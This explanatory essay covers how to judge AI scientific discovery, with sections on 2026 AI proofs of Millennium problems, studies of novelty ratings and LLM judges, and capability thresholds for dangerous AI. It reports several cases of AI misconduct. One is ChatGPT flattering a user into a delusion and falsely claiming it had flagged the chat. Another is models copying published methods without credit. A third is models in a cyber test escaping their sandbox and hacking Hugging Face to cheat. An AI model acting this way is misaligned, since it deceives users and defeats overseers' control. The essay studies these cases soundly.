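The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point at which its speed grows without limit. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased system had proved that singularities can occur. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important yet from an AI model, if it holds up.

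Four weeks later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about one published group for every eleven problems. This ratio is not quite a success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.

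Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A proof that passes is very likely to be valid, but people still have to confirm that the Lean file states the problem they wanted to solve. If they want to learn from the written proof, they also have to confirm that it makes the same argument as the Lean version.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that a written Navier–Stokes argument and its Lean version don't match. The paper begins with a simple example of how such a mismatch can arise. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, Astra produced a valid proof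 with the correct factors. Someone who knew only that the Lean version had passed might have concluded that the original was sound.

The discrepancies in the Navier–Stokes proof are subtler. At one point the paper controls *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the function it came from. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it proves a weaker result. At another point the two versions prove different bounds by different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch may therefore matter little to someone who wants to know whether singularities exist, but it matters much more to an examiner looking for the step where the insight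 occurred, because the argument people can read is not the one Lean verified.

The 722 manuscripts are less reliable as a group. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 others. A company representative said that OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification (reported by Retraction Watch and repeated in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). Specialists could not have read all 722 manuscripts in a day, so the small number of withdrawals is weak evidence that the rest are correct.

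Later announcements have had more outside scrutiny. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between particles, is mathematically well founded. This is the first half of another Millennium problem. Mint reported in *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that five outside physicists checked the Lean version and said on 10 November that they were satisfied it matched the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

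On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers thin out. The number theorist James Maynard said he was 98 or 99% confident in the proof. Two Hindustan Times articles differ on how far others have checked it. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it, but the later *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the team has reported confirming that the formal statement matches the hypothesis. Both could be true if the specialists checked only that the code runs.

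### Whether the results were new

A correct answer to an open problem is new by definition, but the ideas behind it may not be. In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said in its press release that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems for at least a decade. Several specialists spent days reading the nearly 250-page paper and told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. Checking 372 groups of results for borrowed ideas will take far longer than checking these ten results did.

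The Yang–Mills existence proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's programme had no obvious obstacles but was very complicated. He thinks "ten Balabans" would have finished the job by the 1990s. If he is right, the problem stayed open mainly for lack of skilled labour, which AI systems can supply in large amounts. Witten sees no comparable starting point for the second half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that a solution is a long way off. If an AI system solved it soon, that would therefore be much better evidence of new ideas than the existence proof is.

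The strongest case for novelty is the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, the geometry result that used tools from algebraic number theory. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove the conjecture himself and failed. He and a colleague were impressed by the result. The tools already existed, so in Boden's terms the disproof might be combination rather than transformation. But combination can still produce a discovery, as it did when Harvey compared the heart to a pump.

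### Whether they were the system's own

People did a good deal to set up the Navier–Stokes result. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, OpenAI began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. OpenAI then assigned about 10,000 agents to Navier–Stokes, and they produced a proof after 88 hours. OpenAI has since acknowledged that Alpöge and Buckmaster were first to solve their version of the Euler problem.

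The mathematician Terence Tao worries about what this does to open research. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he says that even a rumour can now "trigger a massive amount of AI-powered effort" on someone else's problem. The rumour also matters for judging the system, because it led people at OpenAI to think this area of mathematics was ready to be tackled, and choosing what to tackle is part of what Wolf and others mean by insight. But the rumour did not include a method for constructing a singularity, and nothing in the reports suggests that a person gave the agents one.

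OpenAI makes a stronger claim for the October manuscripts. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) gives the company's account that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, nobody guided the work after the prompt. But OpenAI has not published the prompts, so outsiders can't check whether any of them suggested a method. OpenAI could easily settle the question by publishing them.

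The division of labour is clearer for the Riemann hypothesis because Alpöge described it. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps that he cannot yet fully explain. If the proof is correct, this is good evidence that a specialist with Claude can do what specialists had failed to do for 167 years, but only weak evidence that Claude could have found the proof alone.

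### Whether any of them changed a framework

Each of these results answers an existing question, in terms that mathematicians already used. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that the equations can break down, but engineers will keep using them. Mint reports that Witten considers the Yang–Mills proof a very important milestone but doubts it will change how physicists work. Almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and many published theorems already assume it.

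Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to explain the result. Hindustan Times quotes Maynard as saying, "We really wanted to know why it was true." The number theorist Frank Calegari thinks that proving something and understanding it "are now clearly two quite different things". In the past, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so proof and understanding came together. A Lean proof can establish that a result is true before anyone has extracted the ideas from its code, and a field cannot reorganise itself around those ideas until someone does. Calegari thinks the work on the Riemann hypothesis can now begin. If that work produces a new way of thinking about prime numbers, historians will have to decide how much credit belongs to Claude and how much to the people who made sense of its proof.

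OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis comes closest to a change of framework. The hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Computer scientists had long assumed it was true and used it to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. If it is false, those arguments lose their basis. This would be a large change by the measure Schapiro and colleagues propose, which counts the statements that depend on an assumption. It probably would not be a revolution by Kuhn's definition, because computer scientists would still ask how fast an algorithm can run and use the same methods to answer. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October and released the model's output, but experts were only starting to work out what it meant at the end of that month.

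The lack of a clear framework change is weaker evidence that AI can't produce one than it seems. OpenAI gave its model a list of open problems, and a system given well-posed problems will mostly return solutions to them. A physicist who spent a year answering other people's questions would also be unlikely to produce a new physics.

### From a test score to an open problem

These discoveries, particularly the disproof of the unit-distance conjecture, refute the claim that AI cannot discover anything. If the disproof doesn't count because it recombines existing ideas, a great deal of human science doesn't count either. A sceptic can still make the narrower claim that no AI system has yet replaced a field's framework or chosen the question that led to a breakthrough. Nothing announced by late November 2026 clearly refutes that claim, and these are the abilities a breakthrough score is supposed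 to measure.

The second premise in the argument from a score to a danger is that insight shown in a test carries over to open problems. The discoveries show that AI systems can solve open problems, but not that a test score would have predicted which systems could. GPT-6 Astra produced the ten results that OpenAI published in August, yet it got only 29.4% for insight on EurekaBench, well behind Claude Fable 5.1. The two performances aren't strictly comparable, because EurekaBench has no mathematics problems and allows only four hours per problem. Still, the EurekaBench score alone would have given no reason to expect the August results.

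Researchers could test the premise directly with OpenAI's 4,000 problems. They could give ten or more models with known breakthrough scores the same sample of still-open problems, with the same prompts and computing budget, and count the solutions that pass Lean and that specialists accept as faithful to the problem. If models with higher breakthrough scores solved more problems than other models of similar general ability, that would support the premise, at least for mathematics. If general ability predicted the solutions just as well, adding the breakthrough score wouldn't improve the prediction.

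A good result at finding proofs would be hard to extend to other sciences. In medicine or materials science, no software can confirm an answer that nobody understands, so someone has to run the experiment. Agents in TruthInsightBench scored very low on the control tests and robustness checks that such experiments need. A system could become excellent at finding proofs without getting any better at these.

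## Ratings of novelty by experts and by language models

The easiest way to score an idea is to ask someone to read it and rate how new or important it is. This doesn't require withholding an answer or running an experiment, and the same scale works for physics and medicine. But the score is an opinion about a description of an idea, so its value as evidence depends on who gives it and whether it predicts later outcomes.

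### Ratings before and after the work is done

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran a large blind comparison of research ideas from people and from a language model. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, to each propose a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the writing would not reveal the source. Seventy-nine researchers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, wrote 298 reviews.

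Reviewers rated novelty on a scale of 1 to 10, giving the human ideas an average of 4.84 and the model's ideas 5.64. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher overall, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. Reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

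Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then tested what happened when people carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers; 19 of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the core method. Fifty-eight reviewers who did not know the source of the ideas rated the results.

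| Average rating (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Ratings of the model's ideas fell significantly more than ratings of the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas had higher final ratings on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance.

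Reviewers of a proposal can assume that it will work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that there might be no paper if they failed. Reviewers of the finished projects could see weak results and missing comparisons. Six of the model's proposals also included studies with human raters that the budget could not cover, so the researchers had to use automatic scoring instead. Leaving out those six did not change the main result.

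The drop shows that the first reviewers had overrated the model's ideas as a group. A rating has predictive validity, a form of criterion evidence, only if higher-rated ideas also turn out better than lower-rated ones. Among the model's ideas, the correlation between ratings before and after execution was −0.02 for novelty and −0.32 for excitement. Among the human ideas, it was −0.08 for novelty and 0.21 for excitement. These figures neither support nor refute the predictive validity of novelty ratings. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of −0.02 is compatible with a true value between about −0.4 and 0.4, and disagreement among reviewers makes any real relationship look weaker.

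All of these scores also fall far short of paradigm-shifting insight. On the 2025 study's review form, a 6 for novelty means that an idea differs notably from earlier work but still builds heavily on it. Only a 10 for excitement means that the work would profoundly change the field. So although a model's ideas were rated "more novel" than researchers' ideas, both sets were fairly ordinary.

### Ideas that only looked new

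Reviewers may rate an idea as new because they have not read the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts a total of 50 research documents written by language models and told them to search for copying. Thirty-six were new proposals from the agent Si and colleagues had built. The other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to show what their systems could do.

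In 12 of the 50 documents (24%), the experts found that the model had copied an existing method or borrowed much of its method from a few papers without credit, and the researchers who wrote those papers confirmed it. The total was 18 (36%) including cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the researchers. One of the confirmed cases was a showcase proposal from the 2024 study. It matched a 2023 paper step by step but used new terms, such as "resonance graph" for what the paper called a weighted adjacency matrix. The 2024 study's reviewers had not noticed the match.

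People who are told to look for copying may overestimate it, and in four cases the original authors lowered an expert's similarity score by at least two points out of five. The study also had no comparison group of human proposals, so it cannot show that models copy more than people do. It does show that a novelty rating means little if the rater has not searched the literature.

Automatic checks are a weak substitute for that search. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the content of 480 existing papers as new proposals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88.8% of the copies when given the original, but only 51.3% when it had to find the original with an academic search engine. Finding the source is the hard part, and a model trained on a large share of the scientific literature can draw on papers that neither the rater nor the search engine will find.

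### Newer models

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind review that is the closest thing to a 2026 replication. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them proposals from six language models and half papers that researchers published in 2026. This time the human work scored higher, averaging 54 out of 100 for contribution, against 45 for the models' proposals. The gap was much larger for expected success, 71 against 50, and smallest for presentation, 63 against 58.

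The reversal since 2024 doesn't mean that models have become worse at producing ideas, because Zhong and colleagues compared the models' proposals with published research, a harder standard than ideas that researchers wrote within ten days. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive. One of these, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, still scored higher than the papers on contribution (64 against 54), but lower on expected success (62 against 71). The review was only partly blind, because reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, though they also mistook 39% of the human papers for AI work.

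Zhong and colleagues also looked at proposals that resembled nothing researchers went on to publish. A paradigm-shifting idea might well be among these. Reviewers rated their expected success 26 points lower than that of the papers, compared with 15 points lower for proposals that had a published counterpart. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities. That is probably true of most of them, but low expectations are poor evidence against a rare exception, since Semmelweis's contemporaries would also have rated handwashing as unlikely to succeed.

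*HindSight* (2026) scores generated ideas against papers published later, so it doesn't rely on raters' opinions. It has the same drawback as *The Singularity Gate*, because an idea nobody else has pursued gets no credit.

In another large study, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ideation Arena*, asked 105 computer scientists to choose between pairs of AI-written proposals, and collected more than 6,000 choices. To turn these into a ranking, they gave each system *i* a strength *s* such that:

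probability that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ))

They then converted the strengths to Elo ratings, the system used in chess. GPT-5.1 received 1,294 and DeepSeek V3.2 received 1,100. On the standard Elo scale, this gap means GPT-5.1 should win about 75% of comparisons between the two.

These ratings can rank systems, but they can't serve as a threshold. In the main ranking, Chen and colleagues counted a verdict of "both bad" as a draw, the same as a tie between two good proposals, so a system could rank first without producing a good idea. Its rating would also depend on which systems it was compared with.

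### Language models as judges

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model rate ideas instead. The developer writes a prompt that contains the scale, the idea and sometimes a selection of related papers. The model then produces a score or picks the better of two ideas, in the same way that it produces any other text. Unless the developer adds a search tool or a simulator, the model can check the idea only against the prompt and what it learned in training.

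In the 2024 study, the best such judge agreed with the experts' ranking 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The 14 newer judges that Chen and colleagues tested did better, matching experts' choices on overall quality 59.5% to 72.6% of the time. They were worse on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that no judge's ratings correlated with scientists' ratings above 0.35 on any measure. A correlation of 0.35 means that the judge's scores account for only about 12% of the variation in the scientists' scores.

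Language models also rarely give ratings at the ends of the scale. In a test described in *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), models rated ideas from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). They mostly gave a 3 or 4 and rarely a 1, usually describing some aspect as new even when none was. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found the same clustering near the middle in six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 1,381 ideas written by experts. This is a serious fault for a breakthrough score, because the ideas of interest are the very few that deserve the top rating.

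Generic but fluent writing can also earn credit for novelty. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts and language models compared research questions by how non-obvious they were. Experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, but agreement between experts and models fell as low as 22%. The experts noted that many of the generated questions were worded as if they addressed a gap in the literature but were not original. A claim that nobody has studied two topics together sounds like a research gap whether or not the combination is worth studying.

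The order and length of the proposals had modest effects. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, the rankings of systems barely changed (a correlation of 0.94), although individual verdicts could still have flipped. When two systems were comparably strong, judges chose the longer proposal in 51% to 62% of decisive verdicts, depending on the measure. Human experts favored the longer proposal at a similar rate, 53% to 59%.

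Model judges may also give higher ratings to models from their own family, because the text resembles their own. The disagreements among the judges in *The Singularity Gate* only partly fit this explanation. Researchers could separate the effect of writing style from that of the ideas by having each family of models rewrite the same ideas before the judges rate them.

The judges' sensitivity to small changes in their instructions may be a bigger problem than any of these preferences. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six judges and found that minor rewording of the prompt caused large swings in accuracy, especially on ideas from language models. In one comparison, the judge that was steadier on human ideas collapsed in accuracy on generated ones. A developer who validates a judge on published papers therefore can't assume it will work on a new system's ideas.

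The best argument for using language models as judges is that experts are unreliable too. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another only 58% of the time. The test used just ten pairs of reports, and the uncertainty range for the judge's figure (54% to 80%) includes the experts' 58%. But Chen and colleagues also found that two experts who compared the same pair agreed only 56.8% of the time, so a judge shouldn't be expected to match experts perfectly.

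A language-model judge may therefore be about as good as a single expert at picking the better of two ordinary proposals. Si and colleagues point out that even this would not make its ratings meaningful, because a judge can be consistent by relying on the wrong cues. Averaging the ratings of five experts removes much of the error if their mistakes are unrelated, but running a judge five times does not correct a mistake it makes every time, such as rewarding the language of research gaps.

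### Breakthroughs declared in a conversation

The ratings a chatbot gives to the person it is talking to are the least controlled. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. The discussion moved on to the nature of mathematics and reality, and ChatGPT soon told him that he was creating a new framework (Michigan Public, 2026), which is close to the definition of a paradigm-shifting insight.

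*Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), published in The New York Times that August, reports that Brooks spent nearly 300 hours over about three weeks in the conversation. He came to believe that he had found a revolutionary theory that could, among other things, break encryption, and he contacted cybersecurity agencies. He had doubts throughout. Futurism reports that he asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion more than 50 times and that it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the theory after he consulted a different chatbot, Google's Gemini.

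The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the case as an AI incident in *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), citing inaccurate and overly flattering responses. Milton reports in *Man vs. Machine* (2026) that Brooks is now suing OpenAI, claiming that its product caused his delusion and destroyed his reputation.

Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. Each reply also depends on the conversation so far, so praise on one day can shape answers the next. A request for honesty doesn't remove the thousands of earlier sentences, which can still affect the reply.

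If a chatbot praises nearly everything, its praise carries almost no information. Suppose that one in 1,000 ideas people bring to it is a real breakthrough, and that it calls 99% of the real ones and 95% of the others a breakthrough. The chance that a praised idea is real is:

(0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.95) ≈ 0.00104

The chatbot's praise raises the chance that the idea is a breakthrough from 0.1% to 0.104%. If the chatbot praised only 5% of bad ideas, the chance would be about 1.9%. These figures are invented, but they show why even a much more discerning chatbot would usually be wrong when it announced a breakthrough.

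The same applies when a chatbot says that an idea is too dangerous to release. Such a warning is no substitute for a threat model or a test, and it is partly another compliment, since an idea has to be powerful to be dangerous. Fortune China reports that ChatGPT led Brooks to think the technology that keeps the world running was under imminent threat. ChatGPT also told him several times that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the logs and found that this was false.

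*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, offers advice to people in Brooks's position. It says that far more people have been fooled than have made real breakthroughs, and that most new ideas in science turn out to be wrong, so even someone who feels confident should check. One suggestion is to take the idea to a leading model that has not been part of the conversation. A commenter proposed asking which field's scientists would consider the problem worth solving, and what the experts working on it would say.

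Starting a new conversation removes the accumulated praise, and a second chatbot helped in Brooks's case. But model judges tend to rate ideas as moderately novel even without any earlier conversation with the author, so a moderate rating from a new model does not confirm the idea. A direct test is better where one exists. For example, someone who claims to have broken an encryption method can try to read an encrypted message without the key.

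In the discussion under the post, one participant objected that real breakthroughs can't be ruled out in advance, because people in blind tests have rated models' ideas as highly as human ones. The execution study weakens the argument from blind tests, but the objection has since become stronger because AI systems have helped to solve open problems in mathematics. Another commenter noted that experts often find a good idea unpromising at first, so a check that relies on their first impression may reject it. Both points are reasons to judge each idea on evidence, but not to count a chatbot's enthusiasm as evidence.

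### An idea, the system behind it and the danger of either

People can read a rating of 9 out of 10 as a judgment of an idea, of the system that produced it, or of how dangerous either of them is. The copied proposal in the 2024 study shows that a good idea isn't always evidence of a capable system. The method was good enough for researchers to have published it, but a model that rewords a paper has not shown that it could have come up with the method itself.

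Judging a system's ability also requires knowing how many attempts it needed and who chose among them. The agent in that study generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. Suppose each distinct idea had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being excellent. The chance of at least one excellent idea would be 98% with 4,000 distinct ideas, but only 18% with 200 (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). If a developer published only the best idea, readers could not tell which of these systems produced it. When one of the researchers chose from the agent's ideas himself, the average novelty rating rose from 5.64 to 5.81, so he deserves some of the credit for those ideas.

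Evidence of danger has to come from something other than these novelty ratings. None of the reviewers in these studies rated how much harm an idea could do if someone misused it, and a highly original way of prompting a language model may be harmless. Brooks's theory could not break encryption, yet he says the conversation seriously harmed him. A developer who restricted the chatbot because of its supposed mathematical breakthrough would have been acting on a false rating. To find the actual fault, the developer would have had to test whether the chatbot kept agreeing with a user who was wrong.

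## What makes a capability dangerous and how thresholds are set

Evaluators assess danger by starting with a harm, whereas the reviewers in the novelty studies started with an idea and judged how original it was. The evaluators ask who might cause the harm, what stops those people now, and whether an AI system would remove the obstacle. Their answers make up the threat model. CSIS considers a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

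By this definition, no ability is dangerous in itself. Translating technical manuals is usually harmless, but it could greatly help a group that has a laboratory, money and materials but can't read the instructions. CSIS calls a capability significantly dangerous if it lets more people cause the harm or makes the harm substantially faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal.

### Ladders and gates

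CSIS compares the threat model to a ladder that leads up to a gate, the point at which the harm becomes feasible for the actor. The gate's height represents how hard it is for that actor to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is everything the actor can draw on, including expertise, money, equipment, materials, access and staff. Every actor starts with some rungs, and AI can add others by supplying information, writing code or diagnosing failed experiments.

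The same new capability can matter a great deal to one actor and hardly at all to another. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 of the genomes and recovered 16 working viruses. Designing a whole genome with AI was a new capability, but the researchers also had expert knowledge, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. A well-equipped laboratory would already have most of these, while a novice with the same models would have none of them.

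In cybersecurity, AI can carry out far more of the steps needed to cause harm, because an attack takes place entirely on computers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment, broken into systems at Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat. People had set the task, but the models carried out much of the attack themselves. A threat model can therefore name an AI system as the actor.

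An actor usually has to complete every step, so the chances multiply. The picture is misleading because it suggests that each rung brings the actor a similar distance closer. Suppose an attack requires a workable plan, the right materials and skilled laboratory work, and a group has chances of 20%, 10% and 5% of managing these. Its overall chance is 0.1% (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05). If a model raises the chance of a workable plan to 80%, the overall chance quadruples to 0.4%, but the attack will still almost certainly fail.

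### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Whether a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is acceptable depends on how many people the attack would kill and how often anyone would try it. A risk threshold sets in advance the level of expected harm that counts as unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

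Aircraft engineers can estimate such figures from long records of how parts fail. Nobody has comparable records of attacks carried out with AI, and Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. A developer can test what a model can do before anyone has been harmed.

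To derive a capability threshold in this way, a regulator or company first chooses an acceptable risk. Experts then map the routes to the harm and work out how capable a model would have to be to push the risk above that level. In a very simple case:

added risk per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

Suppose a regulator will accept an added risk of a successful attack of 0.1 percentage points a year. Experts expect one attempt every ten years, with a 1% chance of success if the attackers have no model. The model reaches the limit when it raises that chance to 2%, because 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.001. The capability threshold is then the ability to double an attacker's chance of success.

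When capability is used as a stand-in for risk, the threshold depends on assumptions about the world and does not change if those assumptions are wrong. If there is actually one attempt a year, a model at this threshold adds one percentage point of risk, ten times what the regulator meant to accept. A capability test cannot detect the mistake, because the number of attempts does not affect the model's capability. Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether the capability thresholds companies have chosen keep risk at an acceptable level.

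Risk thresholds require a company to keep its estimated risk below a limit, which gives it a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to do it.

They also discuss thresholds based on the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Computation is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to risk, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer examination.

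### From a threat model to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is detailed enough to show the whole procedure, and its biological threshold makes a good example.

OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Tests must be able to measure abilities that closely track that harm, and someone must be able to describe how the harm would become severe. People must be unable to cause the harm without advanced AI, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

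Three areas meet the criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Nuclear weapons are on a separate list for further research, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study them without classified information. An area can therefore be missing from the main list because it is hard to measure, even if the harm would be enormous. In biology, the main concern at the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds is terrorism by people outside governments using known biological agents.

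A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual" means that evaluators compare what novices can do with the model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021.

**Proxy tasks.** OpenAI can't ask novices to build a weapon, so it tests models on safer, related tasks. One set of questions checks whether a model can supply critical information at each stage, including how to troubleshoot laboratory work. Automated tests come with "indicative thresholds", which are cut scores that OpenAI chose beforehand as signs that a model may have crossed the real threshold. If a model reaches one, OpenAI can order what it calls a deep dive, which may involve outside experts or a laboratory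 study.

**Elicitation.** The test should show what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI tests with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available supporting software. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights, testers should also retrain the model, because anyone with the weights could do the same. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding better elicitation techniques.

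Poor elicitation can hide much of a model's ability, as shown by GPT-6 Astra's very different scores with two harnesses. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that in the first year of its safety policy, some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of several attempts. If a model succeeds on 20% of attempts, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). A test that allows only one attempt would therefore understate the danger from an attacker who can make several and recognise a good answer.

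**Safety margin.** Developers want to act some way before a model reaches the threshold, because users may find better techniques after the test and developers may train a stronger model before the next one. Anthropic's original policy set a sixfold margin in scaling, but it later reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that margin. Anthropic could not predict with confidence how much scaling would take a model over the threshold, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* required a model to be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which left the size of the margin to judgement.

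At OpenAI, when a model reaches the cut score, a group of senior staff reviews the test results and any doubts about the methods. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it has not despite its score, or ask for a deep dive. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

OpenAI tightened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra before it was confident that the model had reached Critical, the higher of its two thresholds, in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule this out, based on its own evaluations and expert assessments. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work on the model, which delayed many training and testing jobs until they met the new standard. On 1 September, after further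 tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology offers the clearest evidence of how far a proxy task can be from the harm. Leading language models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, experimental planning and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied whether this ability helps people doing hands-on biology work. The few earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks.

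Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Among those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The researchers registered their plans in advance and had independent judges assess the results, which makes it harder to attribute the finding to a convenient choice of analysis.

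The percentages correspond to only four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points, so the models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. Hong and colleagues also report signs of a modest benefit. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. From the pooled data, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

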